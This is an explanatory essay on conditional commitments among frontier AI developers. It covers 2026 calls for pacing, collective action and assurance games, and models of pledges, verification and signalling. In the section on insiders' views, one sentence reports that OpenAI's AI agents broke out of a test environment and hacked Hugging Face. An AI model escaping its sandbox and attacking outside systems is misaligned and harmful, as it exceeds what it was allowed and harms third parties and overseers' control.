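# Conditional participation as a commitment device in AI safety testing, reporting and governance

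## What conditional participation means and why AI developers discuss it

Conditional participation means joining a shared arrangement only when stated conditions hold, usually that certain others join too. For example, a company that trains advanced AI models might publicly offer to let outside testers examine its models, and to improve those models more slowly, if its main rivals do the same. Until they accept, it carries on as before. States have long used this device in treaties that bind nobody until enough countries have ratified them. It became an active topic in AI in 2026, when the heads of several leading companies said development should slow down and made most of their proposals depend on what the others would do.

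These companies are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Like most leaders of these companies, he did not propose a halt.

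Three months earlier, Anthropic had come close to making the offer described above. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on AI systems that could design their own successors, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

### Why each company waits

If a developer holds a model back for three months of extra testing, it loses three months of sales, and perhaps some customers and investors, to a rival that released on time. The delay lowers the chance of a serious accident, or of a model that helps an attacker, and everybody benefits from that, including the rival. Each company, if it considers only its own interests, therefore does best when the others are careful and it is not, and worst when it alone is careful. If they all reason this way, nobody slows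 down, even if they would all prefer that everybody did.

This is a collective action problem, and benefiting from others' restraint without contributing to it is free riding. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies the idea to AI using a definition from earlier work by Amanda Askell and others, in which all the parties would gain if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest.

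The problem is worse in AI development than in the usual textbook cases. A factory that cuts its emissions alone still makes the air a little cleaner, but a developer that slows down alone may not reduce the danger at all, because the danger comes from whichever company is ahead, and a more reckless company may take the lead. Favaro and Clark warned that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Felstead observed that each company can believe it is the careful one and so conclude that it should keep going.

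Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If the label fits, a company would rather race even when it is certain that its rivals have slowed, and only inspection and penalties will hold it to a promise. The situation may instead be what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if it were sure the others would, and races only because it fears slowing down alone. A believable promise would then be nearly enough to get them all to slow down. Anthropic's essay has elements of both games. The company expects that it would slow down if others did, but it also says the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, since whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead. Much of the disagreement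 about conditional offers is over which game the developers are playing.

Restraint also burdens some companies more than others. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers a coordinated delay of one or two weeks in every quarter and assumes that Chinese developers trail American ones by three to six months. For a company such as DeepSeek, a few weeks would be small compared with the existing gap, and the gap would narrow if the American companies slowed down too. The same delay would therefore burden the leader more than the follower, which might make the follower easier to recruit than the leader.

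The companies' behaviour alone does not show what they want. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead attributes this to a lack of confidence that others would follow. That may be right, but companies unwilling to pause on any terms would also have continued training.

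### How people inside the companies describe it

On 28 July 2026 employees of the frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The signatories believe that the automation of AI research may be close and could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They describe a collective action problem in which each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

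The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need. The Decoder stressed in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause, and that the signatories disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, valued the common knowledge that the statement creates. He also hoped that the companies would voluntarily start designing mechanisms before the government stepped in.

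So the statement is good evidence of how many well-placed people see their position. It is weaker evidence that they see it correctly, because "nobody can slow down alone" is also a convenient thing for a company to believe, and Axios reported that OpenAI helped word the statement. Companies did sometimes slow down alone in 2026. OpenAI paused its own training after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column. Companies can evidently delay by weeks despite the pressure, but nobody outside them can say whether they could delay much longer. The statement describes the problem that conditional offers are meant to solve, but the people who signed it did not promise to slow down if others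 did.

### What makes a promise credible

A company that plans to invite outside testers can change that plan next month without giving anyone grounds for complaint. A company that makes a commitment gives up some of that freedom, because it is telling others they can rely on it. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety promises, urges companies to distinguish plans from binding commitments when they publish either. A conditional commitment is a promise to act in a stated way if others act in a stated way.

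A promise is credible if, when the time comes, its maker will have reason to keep it or will find it hard to break. Suppose Anna tells her flatmate Ben that she will clean the kitchen on Saturday if he cleans the bathroom on Friday. By Saturday she will have a clean bathroom and little reason to clean the kitchen. Ben can foresee this on Friday and leave the bathroom as it is, so Anna might be sincere and still fail to persuade him. Her promise would be more credible if she gave £50 to a neighbour, who would return it once the kitchen was clean. She may not need the deposit if she and Ben will share the flat for years, because she will want him to trust her again. In both cases, someone has to decide what counts as clean.

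Anthropic's June 2026 statement is fairly weak by this standard. "We expect that we would" is more a forecast than a promise, it depends on verification systems that do not yet exist, and the company named no penalty for going back on it. This makes it close to cheap talk, a statement that has no consequences for its maker whether it is true or false. It is perhaps not entirely cheap talk, because a company preparing to sell shares takes some risk when it announces that it might stop developing its main product.

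### Three kinds of condition

In AI policy, "conditional commitment" has several meanings. Here it means a commitment that depends on what other parties do. AI Lab Watch recommends such commitments for measures that would be worthwhile if every frontier developer took them but costly and ineffective if only one did. It says a company should commit to taking these measures if it gets assurance that the others will too, and should explain what would count as assurance.

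An if-then commitment depends on what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of a model that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. The developer names a "tripwire capability" in advance and must add protections if a model reaches it, which avoids the expense of protecting models that pose no such risk. Because the commitment does not depend on what rival developers do, it does not by itself address a developer's fear of acting alone.

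A competitor clause is a term in a developer's own safety policy that loosens a duty if competitors do not carry the same duty, for example by letting the company drop a safeguard once a rival has released a comparable model without it. A conditional offer ("I will if you will") and a competitor clause ("I will unless you don't") lead to the same conduct when everyone can see what everyone else is doing, but they differ under uncertainty. A company that has made a conditional offer keeps racing until it is satisfied that the others have joined, whereas a company with a competitor clause keeps its safeguard until it is satisfied that a rival has gone without. Only the clause therefore produces any restraint while companies are unsure what their rivals are doing. However, the company itself may be the one that judges whether a rival's conduct has released it from the duty.

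One scheme can combine different kinds of conditional commitment. In Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer pauses certain work when its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, which is an if-then commitment. The other developers are then notified and pause related work too, so their actions depend on a rival's test results.

### What complete terms contain

Everything that made Anna's promise hard to rely on comes back at the scale of companies, and published terms are supposed to deal with it. Published terms are the public text of an offer. A complete set answers these questions:

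- Who must join before the terms bind anyone? This is the participation threshold, a number of members or a list of names. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one for individuals: researchers would leave capability work for some months if enough of their peers across the frontier companies pledged the same. A reader of that proposal estimated that the less trustworthy developers run only two to five months behind, so that a stoppage of a year could not work without people from xAI.
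- What must each member do? "Slow down" is too vague to keep or to break. A minimum number of weeks between releases is not, provided that the text also defines a release.
- What starts the duty, and what ends it? In *Coordinated Pausing* a failed test starts it, and work resumes when the model meets set safety thresholds.
- Who checks? It could be a single auditor for all the companies, or embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with continuing access to its systems, records and staff.
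- Who decides disputes?

The threshold is the part of an offer that matters most politically. If all five of the developers named earlier must join, each is pivotal, meaning that it can prevent the arrangement from starting by refusing to join. If four are enough, a single holdout cannot stop the arrangement, but it can benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself.

Stating complete terms carries legal risk in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause might fall under that rule. Features that would make the pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defection, also prove that an agreement exists. A vague offer reduces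 the company's legal risk but is less useful to its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a more relaxed view in September, saying that his company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### What supporters claim

Supporters make three claims for conditional offers. One is that they make joining safe, because a company that accepts owes nothing until the others have joined too and so can't end up as the only one to slow down. Formal models can show whether this follows from assumptions about what each company wants and can observe, but not whether those assumptions are true of OpenAI or Anthropic. Laboratory experiments test whether real people cooperate more when they can make such promises, but usually with small sums of money and no shareholders.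 Treaties with participation thresholds involve stakes closer to those AI companies face. But governments choose which treaties to write and join, so a treaty that everyone kept may only have required what its members already meant to do.

Supporters also expect the offer to put the blame for failure on whoever refuses it. Early reactions to Anthropic's essay suggest that suspicion can just as easily fall on the company making the offer. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing the week before, and that some observers wondered whether the essay was meant to stir up hype. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and smaller ones cannot. Survey experiments can measure whether people blame a company or government for refusing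 a conditional offer in a case described to them, but not whether the blame would last or harm the refuser. Evidence on that has to come from episodes such as the arms-control offers of the twentieth century, which had real audiences and real motives for propaganda.

The most ambitious claim about conditional offers is that they reveal intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, applied this idea in December 2026 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Dario Amodei had called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Taking up a request by the writer Scott Alexander, Mowshowitz asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. The answer would show whether rivals were the obstacle or Amodei had other reasons for opposing a pause. Mowshowitz suspected the latter.

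A company may risk nothing by agreeing conditionally. The less likely the condition is to be met, the less the company risks, and one that never intended to slow down could safely offer to do so if every other developer in the world did first. An offer is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have much to lose by making it. Signalling models specify when that is true. Arms-control history provides a partial check, because historians can sometimes use archives opened decades later to compare what a government offered with what it privately wanted. No such archive exists yet for the AI companies. Their record in 2026 is the most direct evidence on all three claims, but it covers only a handful of firms over a few months, and outsiders know the firms' motives mostly from what the firms chose to publish.

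## How a conditional offer changes the decision to join: formal models

A small game shows when a conditional offer makes joining safe, and what is lost in exchange. Three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, can each join a testing regime in which outside assessors examine models before release. A developer that joins loses 3 in delay and staff time. Each member makes a serious accident less likely for the whole industry, which is worth 2 to every developer, member or not. The units are arbitrary.

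| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | – | 9 |

If each developer simply decides whether to join, none will. A developer gains 2 from its own membership and gives up 3, so joining leaves it 1 worse off whatever the others do. All three get 0, although each would get 3 if all joined. "Nobody joins" is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, which is the less favorable of the two games that real developers might be playing.

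### All three, or at least two

Suppose each developer publishes an offer instead of a decision, and assume for now that an offer binds its maker once its condition holds. Ash and Birch publish "I join if all three join". Cedar can publish the same offer and get 3, or refuse and get 0. Each developer is pivotal in this way, so full membership is an equilibrium. Publishing is also safe, because if another developer stays silent, the offer never takes effect and its maker gets 0, the same as without the offer. Under these assumptions, the supporters' first claim, that a conditional offer removes the danger of acting alone, is true.

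This offer fails if even one party refuses. Cedar may face higher costs than the others. If joining cost it 7, full membership would leave it with −1 and it would refuse. Ash and Birch would then get nothing, although they could have had 1 each by joining without Cedar.

The offer "I join if at least two join" still works after such a refusal, because Ash and Birch join anyway. But it also gives Cedar a reason to refuse even at its ordinary cost of 3. Once the other two are certain to go ahead, Cedar gets 4 by staying out and only 3 by joining. The stable outcomes have two members and one free rider. Each developer would like to be the free rider, so each may wait for the other two to publish first. If they cannot agree on who stays out, each may choose at random whether to publish. Publishing and waiting have the same expected payoff when each developer publishes with a probability of two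 thirds, and the regime then fails to start about one time in four.

With either threshold, "nobody offers" remains an equilibrium. If Birch and Cedar are silent, Ash cannot meet the condition alone, so it neither gains nor loses by publishing an offer. In practice, publishing has some downside, such as the need for legal advice or the kind of suspicion that Anthropic's June essay attracted. Even a small downside makes silence the better choice for a developer that expects the others to stay silent. The all-three offer therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into something close to an assurance game, in which developers still have to expect one another to take part.

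Economists call a pledge that takes effect only when enough people make it an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use the idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a variant, the dominant assurance contract, which removes the silent equilibrium by having an organiser pay a bonus to everyone who signed if the threshold is not reached. Suppose a foundation promises 0.5 to each developer whose all-three offer fails. A developer that publishes an offer then gets 3 if the others publish and 0.5 if they don't, while a silent one gets 0 either way. All three should publish, and the foundation should never have to pay. The bonus would not remove the temptation to stay out under the threshold of two, because the regime would still start without the outsider, which would collect its 4.

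### The threat inside the promise

The idea that a player can gain by giving up some of its own freedom goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of a player who hands its move to an agent with an irreversible instruction. An unconditional instruction would not help Ash. If Ash binds itself to join whatever the others do, Birch and Cedar still lose 1 by joining, so they stay out and Ash ends up with −1. More generally, according to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), no unconditional commitment by one side brings about mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling wrote in 1956 that a player "must commit himself to a conditional choice", which *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) identifies as an early source of the idea of conditional commitment.

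He was writing about threats, and the all-three offer contains one. Ash promises to join if both others do and threatens to stay out if either does not. Cedar has a reason to join only if it believes the threat. But if Cedar refused, Ash and Birch would each gain 1 by forming a regime of two. If Cedar expects them to do that, it will refuse and receive its 4. A company that publishes an all-three offer therefore has to convince others that it would reject a smaller deal that benefited it. This may be harder than convincing them that it would keep its word once everybody had joined.

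Economists have studied this problem in environmental treaties for decades. In a 1994 article, Scott Barrett called an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given that the remaining members then do whatever is best for them. In the three-developer game, a regime of two passes this test. If Birch leaves, Ash will not carry on alone, so Birch's payoff falls from 1 to 0, and Cedar's would fall from 4 to 3 if it joined. A regime of three fails because if one developer left, the other two would carry on. Barrett's model has many countries and lets them choose how much to cut pollution. He concluded that a self-enforcing treaty attracts many members only when they have little to gain from cooperating.

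A minimum participation clause is a way for members to commit themselves. In a 2009 model by Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice, countries first choose the minimum and then decide whether to sign. They found that countries, including some that did not intend to join, would agree to a binding minimum. The three developers would face a similar choice. A developer that doesn't know who would end up outside should prefer a threshold of three, which gives it a payoff of 3, to a threshold of two, which gives it 2 on average if the outsider is picked by chance. But a developer that is confident it would be the outsider should argue for two.

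### Why "I will if you will" is circular

The offers so far have each named a number of members, but a set of conditional offers does not always determine who joins. If all three developers say that they will join if the others join, their offers are consistent both with everybody joining and with nobody joining. Other sets of offers are consistent with no outcome. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so each price would have to be lower than the other. In the testing game, Ash might promise to join if Birch does, while Birch, hoping to free ride, promises to join only if Ash does not.

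Earlier theorists tried to avoid the loop with hierarchies of reactions to reactions, which proved too complicated for much use. Kalai and colleagues found a simpler way, which is to make each promise depend on the other side's promise and never on the resulting action. In their example, each spouse in a divorce can hire either a tough lawyer, who is aggressive towards everyone, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. A flexible lawyer only has to know which kind of lawyer is on the other side, so there is no loop. Two flexible lawyers cooperate, and a spouse who switches to a tough one faces aggression in return. The developers could do the same by each publishing "I join if both others have published this same text". Anyone can check the published texts before any developer acts.

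The commitment folk theorem concerns promises of this sort in games with two players and finitely many choices. For every such game, there is a set of conditional promises with which the players can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure against the most hostile opponent. The promises are voluntary, since each player can still play the original game uncommitted. The argument extends to more players if those who punish a defector can coordinate. The name "folk theorem" comes from a similar result about games that the same players repeat many times.

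In the testing game, a developer can always secure 0 by staying out. Full membership gives every developer at least that much, but so do a regime with two members and complete failure. The theorem therefore shows that conditional promises can support cooperation, but gives no reason to expect that they will. The paper that proves the theorem also warns that its commitment devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life.

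Multiplicity also makes it hard for the parties to settle on the same contract. Kalai and colleagues describe an estate agent's office with many contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. If Ash's text requires five weeks of testing and Birch's requires six, each may be waiting for a document that the other never published. Talking beforehand would help, even if the talk is non-binding, because neither side gains from signing a contract that the other has not signed. Developers therefore have a good reason to negotiate a common text before publishing, but in the United States antitrust lawyers worry about this kind of contact between competitors.

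### Heitzig's conditional commitment functions

Participants can make different offers if there is a rule for combining them. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research devised such a rule with climate policy in mind and set it out in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025).

1. Each player submits a conditional commitment function, which is a schedule of the most it will do for every combination of things the others might do. The schedule may take any form, except that it must never fall when the others do more.
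2. A combination of actions is feasible if it asks nobody to do more than their schedule allows. Writing a_i for player i's action and c_i for its schedule, this means that a_i ≤ c_i(what the others do) for every player.
3. The rule picks the largest feasible combination, and everyone must then carry out their part.

There is always exactly one largest feasible combination. Any two feasible combinations can be merged by giving each player the higher of its two actions. Every player then faces others who do at least as much as in either original combination, so by the condition in step 1 its schedule still allows its action, and the merged combination is also feasible. Merging all the feasible combinations therefore gives one that is at least as large as every other. The same condition excludes promises like Birch's, to join only if Ash does not. When two players each promise "I will if you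 will", choosing the largest combination means that both act.

For a yes-or-no decision like joining a testing regime, a reader can work out by hand which developers will join. The method is to assume at first that all three join, remove any developer whose condition fails, and recheck the rest until nobody else drops out.

| Ash joins if | Birch joins if | Cedar joins if | What happens | Payoffs |
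| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both others do | both others do | both others do | nobody drops out | 3, 3, 3 |
| at least one other does | at least one other does | never | Cedar drops out, the other two stay | 1, 1, 4 |
| both others do | at least one other does | never | Cedar drops out, then Ash, then Birch | 0, 0, 0 |
| always | at least one other does | both others do | nobody drops out | 3, 3, 3 |

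In the third case, Ash's demanding condition prevents a two-member regime that would have suited both Ash and Birch. In the last case, three different offers are compatible, but this is not an equilibrium because Cedar could withdraw its offer, leave Ash and Birch bound to each other, and get 4.

Heitzig proves two theorems about which outcomes can be equilibria under his rule. If players can only change their offers one at a time, any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be with no contributions can be an equilibrium, even if it is inefficient. In the testing game, these outcomes are full membership, each regime of two, and no regime at all. A strong equilibrium meets a stricter condition, that no group of players can all gain by changing their offers together. Heitzig shows that the strong equilibrium outcomes are exactly the core, the set of outcomes that no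 group could improve on for all its members if everyone outside the group contributed nothing.

The outcome in which nobody offers fails that test, because all three developers would gain by switching together to offers to join if all three do. A regime of only Ash and Birch passes, because the two cannot do better by themselves and Cedar will not give up its payoff of 4. So even developers who coordinate perfectly may settle on a total payoff of 6 when 9 was available.

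Schedules with several steps can do better than a single threshold. Suppose developers can also test at half strength, which costs 1.5 and gives each developer a benefit of 1. Ash and Birch each offer to test in full if both others do, and at half strength if only one other takes part. Cedar would now get only 2 by staying out, so it prefers to join and get 3. Any reduced strength below three quarters would have the same effect. If Cedar refuses for other reasons, Ash and Birch still get 0.5 each, whereas they would get nothing if their offers required all three to take part. But after a refusal, Ash and Birch would rather both test in full and get 1 each, so Cedar must again believe that they will hold back even though this leaves them worse off.

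*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) suggests that countries could put the rule into practice by passing separate laws, without negotiating a treaty. The proposal is modeled on the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, through which American states commit to an electoral reform that takes effect once enough other states have done the same. In the paper's example, country A offers to cut one gigaton of carbon at home for every two cut worldwide, up to 10 gigatons. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 gigatons if the worldwide total is at least 30. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 add up to 34 and satisfy all four laws, so they become binding at once. Without D, the total could not exceed 26, so B and C would drop out. A would then owe nothing, because it offered to cut only half the worldwide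 total and its own cuts would be the entire total.

Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, a draft he calls very preliminary, extends binding conditional promises to a broader class of dilemmas and also finds that players who keep adjusting their promises reach efficient outcomes. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), players submit their reactions to one another's actions, and a smart contract, a program that executes an agreement automatically, computes an outcome consistent with all of them. This would suit promises to pay money, which a program can hold and release, better than promises to let testers into a company's offices.

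These models apply whether or not the cooperation benefits anyone outside the group. In one of Heitzig's examples, three firms use conditional promises to cut output and raise prices, and Kalai and colleagues note that promises to match competitors' prices can sustain a monopoly price. Customers lose in both cases. A court would have difficulty telling whom a conditional agreement among AI developers benefits, because slower model releases could protect the public, the developers' profits, or both.

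### Pledges in a race

Joining a testing regime is a single decision, but developers compete over many months and can fall behind. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models voluntary pledges in such a race. Two teams compete for a large prize over a series of rounds. A team that takes safety precautions pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. A team that ignores them avoids this cost and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the main example, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. The model has a population of 100 such teams, which tend to copy strategies that have done well.

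Without pledges, the result depends on the probability of disaster. At speed 1.5, when that probability is below about 33%, carelessness is common and is also better for the players as a group. Above about 78%, players choose safety. In between, they would be better off if everyone chose safety, but carelessness still spreads.

Han and colleagues then allow the teams to pledge safety before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both teams make it, so it is a simple form of conditional participation. The other team or an outside institution can punish a team that breaks the pledge by slowing it down. Teams that never pledged may take risks freely. Some teams pledge and cheat, and others keep their pledge but leave the punishing to others. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful teams pledge, act safely if the other team has also pledged, punish it if it cheats, and take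 risks if it hasn't pledged.

Pledges reduced unsafe conduct in the middle range, particularly when punishing greatly slowed the team that imposed it. They also did not slow low-risk races, whereas punishing all unsafe conduct slowed those races without benefiting the players. This favours pledges over a blanket rule, but the result depends on effective punishment. In the most favourable case, punishing slowed the cheat from speed 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher only from 1 to 0.7. When punishing slowed both by the same amount, some cheats survived. The equivalent punishment for an AI company is unclear, because it has no obvious way to slow a rival down. Han and colleagues suggest damage to the cheat's public reputation.

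A more serious objection is that, in this model, the careless team loses its own gains in a disaster and nobody else is harmed. When risk-taking comes out as best for the group, the group includes only the racing teams, not the people who might be hurt by an AI accident. The result is therefore weak support for leaving low-risk races unregulated. The pledges are also only between pairs of teams, although *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) uses a similar design for groups, in which a commitment forms once enough members accept it.

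Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two profit-seeking firms would limit their speed of development without any binding promises. Each firm can develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The firms' behaviour depends on how the risk of racing, averaged into a single rate, compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

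In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Below a risk of 0.5, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so neither would accept a conditional offer to pace. Above 1, always racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but either pacing or racing can be an equilibrium, depending on what each expects of the other. At a risk of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing does about 1.5% worse than if it had raced too. This middle region is the assurance game, where a believable offer could be enough to move the firms from racing to pacing without court enforcement.

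This holds only if the firms can see each other's progress. When Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its progress until it deploys a model, a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. For much of the middle region, the firms can then sustain pacing only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough. With a longer delay, both firms would still prefer pacing to racing, but each would gain by racing in secret, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Which of the two games developers are playing may therefore depend partly on how soon they learn of one another's progress.

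A firm's position in the race also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and only the leader slows down. People behaved somewhat similarly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Both results are evidence against the suggestion that trailing developers would be easier to recruit, at least if the terms would keep them behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons for racing: impatience, indifference to the risk that a firm imposes on others, and competition for the prize. A promise from rivals can weaken the competitive motive but not impatience.

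### What happens after the condition is met

In all the models of conditional promises, the promise must bind once its condition holds, and someone must observe whether its maker complies. Under full membership of the testing regime, each developer gets 3. If Cedar signs up and then secretly skips the tests, it saves 3 and loses only the benefit of 2 from its own testing, so it ends up with 4. The conditional offer got Cedar to sign, but Cedar still gains 1 by cheating, the same gain that kept every developer out before the offer. To remove the temptation, the penalty for cheating multiplied by the chance of being caught must be greater than 1. If inspectors would catch Cedar one time in four, the penalty must exceed 4, which is more than the 3 that full membership is worth to Cedar.

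Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations assumed full compliance and that weakly binding laws would need monitoring and sanctions, as any treaty does. A companion paper, *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 3)* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023), adds that governments may misreport what they do, that others may see it only roughly and after a delay, and that a government may sincerely promise something it cannot deliver at home.

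How quickly others must detect a defection depends on what the defector can gain in the meantime. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about using computer chips to verify agreements between states, gives a two-player example. If winning an AI race is worth at most one and a half times as much as cooperating, and the race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as a defector's chance of winning stays below 74%. Slow detection raises that chance. Violations are easier to observe when there are only a few developers, as *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out, but each agreement still needs its own verification system, which the parties have to pay for before they can rely on one another's promises.

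## What an offer or a refusal reveals: models of signalling and blame

The three developers in the testing game knew one another's payoffs. Real developers have to guess, and the public knows even less. Suppose Ash offers to slow its development if its rivals slow theirs. If they accepted, a sincere Ash would gain because it wants everyone to slow down, while an insincere Ash would lose because it wants to keep racing and made the offer only to look responsible. Either could make the offer in the same words, so the supporters' claims about blame and intentions depend on whether outsiders can tell a sincere offer from an insincere one.

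### Offers that cost nothing

Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker wants the listener to believe the truth, but not when every kind of speaker wants the listener to believe the same thing. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant, Sally, and a firm with two openings, a demanding job that suits able people and an easy job that suits everyone else. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the firm can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and the firm cannot easily monitor her work, she wants that job whatever her ability, so her claim to be able is uninformative.

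Ash's offer resembles the second case. Whether or not Ash is sincere, it wants its rivals to believe the offer. If Ash is sincere, they may then slow down too, and if it is insincere, it could take the lead while they slowed down. Either way, Ash would like regulators and the public to think well of it.

Partial honesty is possible when the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little. In a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that Farrell and Rabin describe, Sally wants a firm to think her slightly abler than she is, but does not want a job she can't handle. The firm can trust a rough claim from her but not a precise one, because moving up a whole category would exaggerate her ability more than she wants. A developer prepared to slow down by two months a year might similarly claim three, but would not want its rivals to ask for twelve. The rivals could believe that it would slow down by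 some months without trusting the exact figure.

Cheap talk on several issues can also convey information when talk on one issue would convey none. Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh showed this in 2007, and Trager (2024) cites their result in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*. A developer that wants to look cooperative will claim to favour both outside testing and slower releases. If it has to rank them, it has less reason to lie, because it can only rank one higher by ranking the other lower.

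A published offer also reaches investors, rivals and regulators at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, found that a second audience can either discipline a speaker or undermine what it tells the first. A company that privately promises uninterrupted growth to investors and restraint to regulators cannot put both promises in one public text. But a company that would have been frank with its rivals alone may exaggerate its willingness to participate because regulators are listening.

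Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people lie less than game theory suggests. An offer is therefore some evidence of sincerity even if making it places no burden on the developer, but better evidence requires a burden that would bother an insincere developer more than a sincere one.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to make a signal costly. It can sink costs by spending something now that it will not get back, for example by mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to lose something later if it fails to do what it said. Anna's £50 deposit with her neighbour tied her hands, because she would lose it only if she left the kitchen dirty. A developer could sink costs by hiring staff to support outside evaluators before any rival had agreed to join. It could tie its hands by leaving money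 with a trustee, who would give it away if the developer broke its promise.

Governments usually commit themselves by taking a public position. In Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), a leader who backs down in a crisis incurs "audience costs", the penalty that voters or other domestic audiences impose, and these costs grow as the public confrontation continues. An opponent can therefore learn what the leader really wants, because a leader unwilling to fight would back down early.

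In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Tying its hands also suits a sincere developer, which expects to keep its promise and so to face no penalty if all goes well. Fearon also noted, as a puzzle, that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to rule it out in every real case.

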